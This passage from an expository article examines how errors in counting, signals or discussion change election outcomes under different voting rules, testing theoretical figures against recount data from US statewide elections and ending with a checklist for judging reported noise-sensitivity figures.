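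In a large electorate, such exact ties have very little weight in a uniform average, which depends instead on how far errors move the totals compared with the usual margins. An adjacent swap changes an option's Borda score by at most one point, which is small when the scores that two ballots give the same option can differ by up to m − 1 points. Under plurality, most swaps have no effect, but swapping the top two options on a ballot transfers a whole vote.

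We can compare plurality and Borda under random adjacent swaps by converting the swaps into an equivalent rate of redrawn ballots. For k candidates, this rate is εk/(k − 1)² under plurality and 12ε/(k(k² − 1)) under Borda. With three candidates, the rates are 3ε/4 and ε/2. Applying the formula for plurality's limit to these rates gives the last row below.

| Chance that the winner changes, three candidates | Plurality | Borda |
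|---|---|---|
| Worst profile, one adjacent swap | 33% to 50% | at least 67% |
| Average profile, 1% of ballots redrawn | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Average profile, adjacent swap on 1% of ballots | 5.8% | 4.7% |

Borda is less robust than plurality in the first row, equally robust in the second and more robust in the third. With ten candidates and rare adjacent swaps, plurality changes its winner about 3.2 times as often as Borda on average, although plurality has a far better worst-profile guarantee. If votes are close to uniform, the average better predicts how often errors will change results over many elections. The worst-profile figure is more useful when a tie is likely or when nobody can say which profiles to expect.

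## Checking the assumptions against real votes and errors

The standard figure of 6.4% for a majority vote with many voters at δ = 1% depends on four assumptions. Voters choose by fair coin toss, they choose independently of each other, errors occur independently and favour neither side, and the relevant measure is the average over all profiles. Real votes violate all four, so the figure can be too high or too low.

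### Most elections are not close enough

Kalai calls the coin-toss assumption far from realistic. For a majority vote with a known true margin, we can do without it. Let m be the winner's lead in votes. Errors reverse each vote with probability δ, so the recorded lead averages (1 − 2δ)m, with a standard deviation of 2√(nδ(1 − δ)). In a large electorate it is nearly normal, which gives

P(wrong result) ≈ Φ(−(1 − 2δ)m / (2√(nδ(1 − δ)))),

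where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a million votes and δ = 1%, the standard deviation is 199 votes.

| True lead, in votes | Chance that errors reverse it | Share of coin-toss elections with a smaller lead | Share of the 6.4% that these elections contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 8% | 50% |
| 200 | 16% | 16% | 79% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 38% | 99.5% |
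| 1,000 | less than one in a million | 68% | almost 100% |

Almost all of the 6.4% therefore comes from elections that one side wins by less than 0.05% of the vote. Such elections are common when voters choose by coin toss and very rare otherwise. FairVote's *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2023* counts 6,929 statewide general elections in the United States. Officials recounted 36 of them, and the initial lead was within 0.1% of the vote in only 15 of those. If a million voters chose by coin toss, 68% of elections would be that close.

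A more realistic average treats every result from 60–40 one way to 60–40 the other as equally likely. With a million votes and δ = 1%, errors change the result about 0.04% of the time, or about 1/150 of the standard figure. The risk now also depends on the size of the electorate. Four million voters would halve it, because the random part of the error grows in proportion to √n, while a typical lead grows in proportion to n.

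Kalai suggests another check, using the election forecasts of the statistician Nate Silver. Silver simulates many elections based on polls and reports how often one ends in a recount, which is close to a measure of noise sensitivity under realistic voting.

Comparisons between rules can also change with the assumptions. In the coin-toss model, rare errors are about four times as likely to change the result under the US electoral college as under a national popular vote. From its recount data, FairVote estimates that a national popular vote would need a consequential recount once in 1,840 years, and the electoral college perhaps once in nine elections, or 36 years, which is about fifty times as often. That ratio is too high as an estimate of changed results, because it treats every very close state as if it could decide the presidency, and most could not. Still, the electoral college is more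 exposed to errors in both calculations.

### Thresholds away from half

When a rule requires more than a simple majority, even errors that favour neither side cause a systematic bias. If k of n people vote yes and each vote has probability δ of being misrecorded, the recorded yes count averages k + δ(n − 2k), which is closer to an even split than the true count. Under majority rule, this bias narrows the winner's lead but can't reverse it. Under a two-thirds rule, it lowers the average recorded yes count for every proposal near the threshold.

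With a million voters and δ = 1%, a proposal that needs 666,667 recorded votes has an even chance of passing only if about 670,070 people truly support it. One with 668,000 supporters will almost certainly fail. The standard deviation of the recorded count is only 99.5 votes, so random variation matters far less here than the errors' average effect, which is to move the count towards half.

Pourbabaee and Echenique say that their public-good model also covers populations in which high and low values are not equally common, after some rescaling of the payoffs. The same effect limits this claim, because rescaling payoffs does not change the errors. Suppose each of 10,000 people has a 60% chance of placing a high value on a park, the planner builds it if at least 6,000 reports are high, and δ = 10%. The true reports reach the threshold about half the time. The recorded reports average 5,800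 high values and almost never reach it, so about half of all decisions change, compared with 20.5% for majority rule in an evenly split population. A planner who knows δ can reduce this share to about 21% by lowering the threshold to 5,800.

### Voters who influence each other

People who share news, neighbours or a party do not vote independently. How this affects noise sensitivity depends on whether the errors are in the count or in the information voters act on. In the election described earlier from *Thoughts on Noise and Quantum Computation*, for example, wrong signals do far more harm than miscounted votes.

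The model divides the electorate into communities. A fair coin toss decides which candidate each voter's signal favours, and voters see the signals of everyone else in their community. Most voters follow their own signal. But if a community's signals favour one candidate by a margin that would arise by chance with probability at most q, everyone there votes for that candidate. The candidate with the most votes overall wins.

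With a thousand communities of a thousand voters and q = 3.2%, about 63 communities will each vote as a block of a thousand. Together these blocks determine the result, and the typical lead is about 8,000 votes instead of 1,000. Counting errors rarely overcome a lead that size. Errors in the signals are more dangerous because they can switch a community between a divided vote and a unanimous one, which moves hundreds of votes at once.

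| Errors | Chance of a changed result, independent voters | Chance of a changed result, communities |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of votes miscounted | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| 1% of signals reversed | 6.4% | about 18% |
| 40% of votes miscounted | 43.6% | about 18% |

The more extreme contrast described earlier is a limit that the election approaches as the electorate and its communities grow and q falls at suitable rates. The table shows that an election with a million voters is still far from that limit.

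An observer who sees only the votes could not detect errors in the signals, because reversing some of the signals at random does not change the overall distribution of votes. Miscounting does change that distribution.

Amir, Angel and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamical noise sensitivity for the voter model*, study a discussion that continues until everyone agrees. Each person in a connected network starts with a random opinion. At random moments, one person copies a neighbour's current opinion, and copying is equally frequent in both directions along each link.

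Tracing the consensus opinion backwards in time from any person to the neighbour that person copied, and so on to the start, always leads to the same individual. The discussion therefore in effect picks one person at random and adopts their initial opinion. If errors flip each initial opinion with probability δ, the consensus changes with probability δ, just as when one voter decides.

Errors in the discussion do much more damage. Suppose that each act of copying fails to happen with probability ε, and that new ones occur at random to replace them. Amir and colleagues trace the original and the altered discussion backwards together and calculate how often both lead to the same person. For n people, the probability is

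1 / (1 + (n − 1)ε).

If the two paths end at different people, the two consensus opinions are independent. With 10,001 people and ε = 1%, the paths end at the same person less than 1% of the time, and the consensus changes 49.5% of the time. Even with ε = 0.01%, the consensus changes a quarter of the time.

The formula holds for every network shape, provided that neighbours copy each other equally often. If everyone instead copies a random neighbour at the same rate, the person at the centre of a star-shaped network has a lasting influence on the result, which changing the discussion does not remove. Few real electorates talk until they agree. Amir and colleagues also describe a version in which people discuss for a fixed time and then take a majority vote, and they ask how long the discussion must last before the result becomes sensitive to changes in it.

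One way to test whether votes are independent is to compare precincts. If everyone voted by coin toss, leads in precincts of a thousand voters would have a standard deviation of about 32 votes, or 3% of the total. Leads in real precincts will vary far more. But this comparison alone can't show whether people influence each other or merely live near others who think alike, and the difference matters for errors in information.

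*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites a 2010 result by Kaniovski that electorates with identical correlations between pairs of voters can differ greatly in how often the majority picks the better of two options. A simulation that reproduces only these correlations may therefore still give the wrong answer.

### Errors that favour one side

Random miscounts mostly cancel, and the small size of the standard figures depends on that. Suppose that errors turn a true yes into a no with probability α, and a true no into a yes with probability β. If yes leads by m votes, the recorded lead averages

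(1 − α − β)m − (α − β)n.

The last term grows in proportion to n, while the random part grows only with √n. With a million votes, a gap of 0.02 percentage points between the two error rates moves the lead by 200 votes, as much as the standard deviation produced by symmetric errors at a rate of 1%.

Here is the effect of various errors on a majority vote among a million people who decide by coin toss.

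| Type of error | Votes affected | Effect on the lead of yes | Chance of a changed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of all votes flip | 1,000 | up or down by about 63 | 2.0% |
| 0.1% of yes votes go missing | 500 | down by 500 | 19% |
| 0.1% of yes votes become no | 500 | down by 1,000 | 34% |

If yes truly led by 600 votes, the one-sided errors in the last row would almost always reverse the result, while the symmetric errors would almost never do so, even though there are twice as many of them. At any fixed rate of one-sided flips, the figure in the last column approaches 50% as the number of voters grows, so majority rule loses the stability it has under symmetric errors. Officials could correct for the bias by moving the threshold, but they seldom know what it is.

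Errors with a shared cause have a similar effect, even if nobody knows in advance which side they will favour. *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds* (2025) simulates this by multiplying each voter's weight by two random factors, one specific to that voter and one shared by all supporters of the same party, both with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. In a party with 300,000 supporters, the individual factors change the total by about 55 votes and the shared factor changes it by about 30,000, so a simulation without the shared factor would make almost any result look safe.

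Wisconsin's 2011 Supreme Court election shows how large a single shared error can be. On election night, JoAnne Kloppenburg led David Prosser statewide. A county clerk then found that a data entry error had left out all the votes from the City of Brookfield, and the correction gave Prosser a net gain of about 7,500 votes. He won the official count by 7,316. In an electorate of 1.5 million, flipping each vote independently with probability δ = 1% would typically move the lead by about 240 votes.

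The layout of a ballot can also affect many voters at once. Ansolabehere and Reeves (2015), in *Using Recounts to Measure the Accuracy of Vote Tabulations*, report that in some Florida counties in 2000, votes counted fell short of ballots cast by as much as 19%, a gap that many observers attributed partly to ballot formats. These votes were lost rather than moved from one candidate to another, but lost votes favour one side when they are concentrated in places that lean the other way. If a county of 100,000 voters splits 60–40 and a confusing ballot spoils 5% of votes at random, the leading candidate's advantage there falls from 20,000 to 19,000. That 1,000-vote change could decide a close statewide race, even though the ballot spoiled both candidates' votes at the same rate.

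### What recounts reveal

A recount gives a second, more careful reading of the same ballots. *Learning from Recounts* (Ansolabehere, Burden and colleagues, 2018) compares the original and recounted totals in two statewide Wisconsin elections, the 2011 court race and the 2016 presidential race, and treats the recount as correct. For each reporting unit, usually one or more wards, it adds up the absolute differences in every candidate's total. These come to 0.21% of the vote in 2011 and 0.59% in 2016.

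Write-in votes explain most of the gap between the two years. Wisconsin accepts a written name even if the voter left the oval next to it empty, and scanners miss such ballots unless poll workers inspect them by eye. Without write-ins, the 2016 figure falls to 0.17%. Ansolabehere and colleagues also find that scanners counted paper ballots more accurately than people did, and that most differences came from administrative errors such as miscopied numbers.

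These percentages are not flip probabilities. A vote moved from one candidate to another counts twice because it changes two totals, while a vote that officials missed counts once. Opposite errors within a unit cancel out. Leaving out write-ins and any errors that cancelled, δ would be about 0.1% in both elections if every difference came from a flip.

We can use the change in the winner's lead to test whether such errors are independent and symmetric. In 2016, the lead grew by 131 votes. Flips at δ = 0.1% would typically move it by about 100, so the assumption holds up well. In 2011, the lead shrank by 312 votes, but independent flips at the same rate would typically move it by only about 80. A change of 312 would be typical only if δ were about 1.6%. The errors that remained after officials corrected the Brookfield mistake were therefore probably not independent.

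Many of the differences are also votes that the first count missed, rather than flips. In both Wisconsin recounts, each of the two leading candidates gained hundreds of votes. FairVote finds that both sides gained votes in 65% of the 36 statewide recounts since 2000. The missed votes are mostly ones that a person can read and a machine can't. In the city of Marinette, for example, hundreds of absentee voters used the wrong kind of pen or marked their ballots incorrectly in 2016.

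The direction of the errors varies with the equipment. In *Recounts and Audits 2016*, Mebane (2017) sorts Wisconsin's reporting units by voting machine and by whether Hillary Clinton's total rose or fell in the recount. Her total rose in 133 units and fell in 37 where officials had used Eagle scanners, but it rose in 48 and fell in 98 among units listed without a machine. If errors were as likely to add votes as to remove them, rises and falls would be about equally common. This shows that errors on the same type of machine tend to go the same way. It does not show that any machine favoured a candidate, since the Eagle scanners may have missed votes for Clinton's opponent just as often, but a type used mainly in one party's strongholds would still bias the statewide result.

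Only three of the 36 recounts changed the winner. The known-margin formula shows how unlikely each reversal would be if errors flipped votes independently. The table uses the recounted lead as the true lead. Minnesota's total of 2.9 million ballots comes from ABC News' *Don't count on a recount to change the winner in close elections*.

| Election | First lead | Opponent's lead after the recount | Chance of a wrong first result at δ = 0.1% | δ at which a shift this large is typical |
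|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington governor, 2004 | 261 | 129 | 11% | 1.4% |
| Vermont auditor, 2006 | 137 | 102 | 0.03% | 7% |
| Minnesota senator, 2008 | 215 | 225 | 2% | 1.7% |

The flip probabilities in the last column are far higher than the 0.1% suggested by the differences within Wisconsin's reporting units, although the shift in Wisconsin's 2011 recount would require about 1.6%. Selection explains some of the difference, because a recount changes the winner only if it shifts the lead a long way. But across all 36 recounts the average shift was 551 votes, or 0.03% of the vote, whereas independent flips at δ = 0.1% in a state with 1.8 million votes would produce an average shift of only about 70 votes. The shifts in Vermont and Minnesota had causes that affect many ballots together. FairVote traces most of the Vermont change to towns that had recorded hand counts inaccurately, and the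 Minnesota result depended largely on legal disputes over what voters had meant.

A planner who takes an error rate from a recount and assumes independent errors will underestimate the risk in a close election. The coin-toss assumption overestimates how often elections are close. These two mistakes partly offset each other in a long-run average, but someone deciding whether to recount a particular close race can't rely on that offset. FairVote recommends an automatic recount whenever the initial lead is within 0.1%. All three recounts that reversed a result began with leads of 0.06% or less.

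### When people misreport their own preferences

Even a perfect count can give the wrong result if people did not report what they wanted. Pourbabaee and Echenique cite several studies of systems that assign people to places using ranked lists, where honest ranking is the best strategy. Hassidim and co-authors found that applicants to graduate programmes misreported their preferences about funding. Rees-Jones, partly with Skowronek, found that some medical students submitted false rankings in the match for hospital posts, mistakenly hoping to gain an advantage. In an experiment by Budish and Kessler, students could not describe their preferences accurately enough for a course-scheduling system.

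This evidence shows that people misreport even when it brings them no benefit, but it gives little support to a model of independent random flips. An applicant who hides an interest in funding probably has a theory about what the programme wants to hear, and others with the same theory will make the same mistake. The errors Budish and Kessler found are closer to random noise, since the students had trouble expressing complicated preferences over many courses.

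These studies also do not provide a value of δ for a referendum. A yes-or-no question is much easier to answer than a long ranking, and under a monotone rule a voter gains nothing by answering it falsely. A researcher could estimate δ by asking the same people the same question twice, with the layout or wording changed at random. If answers mostly changed from yes to no, or the reverse, that would show that the misreports are one-sided.

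### The worst profile, with noise added

The worst case is a better guide than the average when a tie is likely, but it can be too pessimistic. Any majority vote has some set of ballots for which a single ballot decides the result. *Sensitivity and Differential Privacy in Metric Voting with Distortion below Three* (2026) shows that a similar problem affects a broad class of deterministic rules, even with two candidates. The paper proposes choosing the winner by a lottery whose odds are set so that, for a fixed number of candidates, removing any one of n voters changes the outcome probabilities by order 1/n.

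Smoothed analysis lies between the two approaches. An adversary chooses the profile, and then small independent errors change each ballot. If a problem disappears under these errors whichever profile the adversary chooses, it depended on an exact arrangement of votes that would hardly ever occur. Lirong Xia applied a version of this idea to voting in 2020. In *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022) use it to find which failures of voting rules disappear. Their noise parameter φ runs from 0, where ballots stay as they are, to 1, where every ranking is equally likely, as under the coin-toss assumption.

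They show that under practically every standard voting rule, the chance that any group could change the winner tends to zero if the group's size grows more slowly than √n, whatever profile the adversary chose. The outcome changes only at certain boundaries, such as a tie between two candidates. Errors spread the totals over a range of order √n votes, so the totals are unlikely to land close enough to a boundary for a much smaller group to change the winner.

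For a majority vote at δ = 1%, the adversary's best choice is an exact tie. Ten people acting together could then change the recorded result about 8% of the time with a million voters, and 0.8% of the time with a hundred million. Larger groups can have much more influence. If two thousand of a million voters vote together and the rest toss coins, the two thousand decide a majority vote 95% of the time. Kalai cites a theorem that every balanced monotone rule has some group of little more than n/log n voters who can almost always determine the result.

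This protection against small groups does not extend to the noise, which changes about δn ballots, far more than √n. When the vote is nearly tied, these errors make the winner close to a coin toss, whatever the size of the electorate. Smoothed analysis therefore can't replace the known-margin formula, because it tests whether a few additional votes would matter once ordinary errors have occurred.

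Other failures persist despite small errors in the votes. Suppose 40% of voters rank three candidates abc, 35% rank them bca and 25% rank them cba. Plurality elects a, although b would beat a by 60 to 40 and c by 75 to 25. If 1% of the ballots changed, a would still win and b would still beat both rivals head-to-head. Flanigan and colleagues prove that if one of the common rules they study can fail to elect a candidate who beats every other, it still fails on some profiles after small errors. The same holds for three other standard requirements, including that a candidate with a majority of first places must win. These failures occur across whole regions of similar profiles, and small errors do not move a large electorate out of such a region.

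The number of voters needed for noise to help depends on the voting rule. Flanigan and colleagues examine a model in which a ballot's probability is multiplied by φ for every pair of candidates it reverses, so large changes of opinion are very rare. With six candidates, cutting φ from 1/5 to 1/10 at most roughly doubles the number of voters needed to keep ties equally unlikely under plurality or Borda. Under veto, where the candidate with the fewest last places wins, their lower bound on this number grows by a factor of 16 (2⁴, which they misprint as 32).

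Veto does badly because small errors rarely affect last place. If everyone ranks a and b in the top two places, they tie because no one ranks either last, and the tie breaks only if an error moves one of them to last place. With six candidates, a thousand voters and φ = 1/10, the tie survives at least 90% of the time. The guarantee for large electorates is correct, but it is little help in judging veto in an election of ordinary size.

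### Checking a reported figure

Before relying on a published noise sensitivity, it is worth going through these points.

1. Convert the noise level to a flip probability, and find out how often the rule says yes. A low figure for a rule that nearly always says no is not evidence of robustness.
2. Look up the actual margin. Under majority rule with small symmetric errors, a lead above 6√(nδ) votes has less than about a 0.15% chance of reversal. For a million votes and δ = 0.1%, that is 190 votes.
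3. If the threshold is not one half, work out how far errors pull the total towards an even split, using δ(n − 2k).
4. Establish whether the errors affect ballots, opinions or the discussion that formed them. A figure for one does not carry over to another.
5. Compare the error rates in the two directions. Under majority rule, a difference of 2√(δ/n) matters as much as all the random errors together.
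6. List what many ballots have in common, such as a machine, a form or a clerk, and rerun the simulation with an error that affects all of them at once.
7. Check how the researchers measured the error rate. The change in the winner's lead hides errors that cancel, and a lost vote moves the lead half as far as a flipped one.
8. Decide whether the average is the right quantity. For a single election that may be tied, use the known-margin formula at the closest plausible result.
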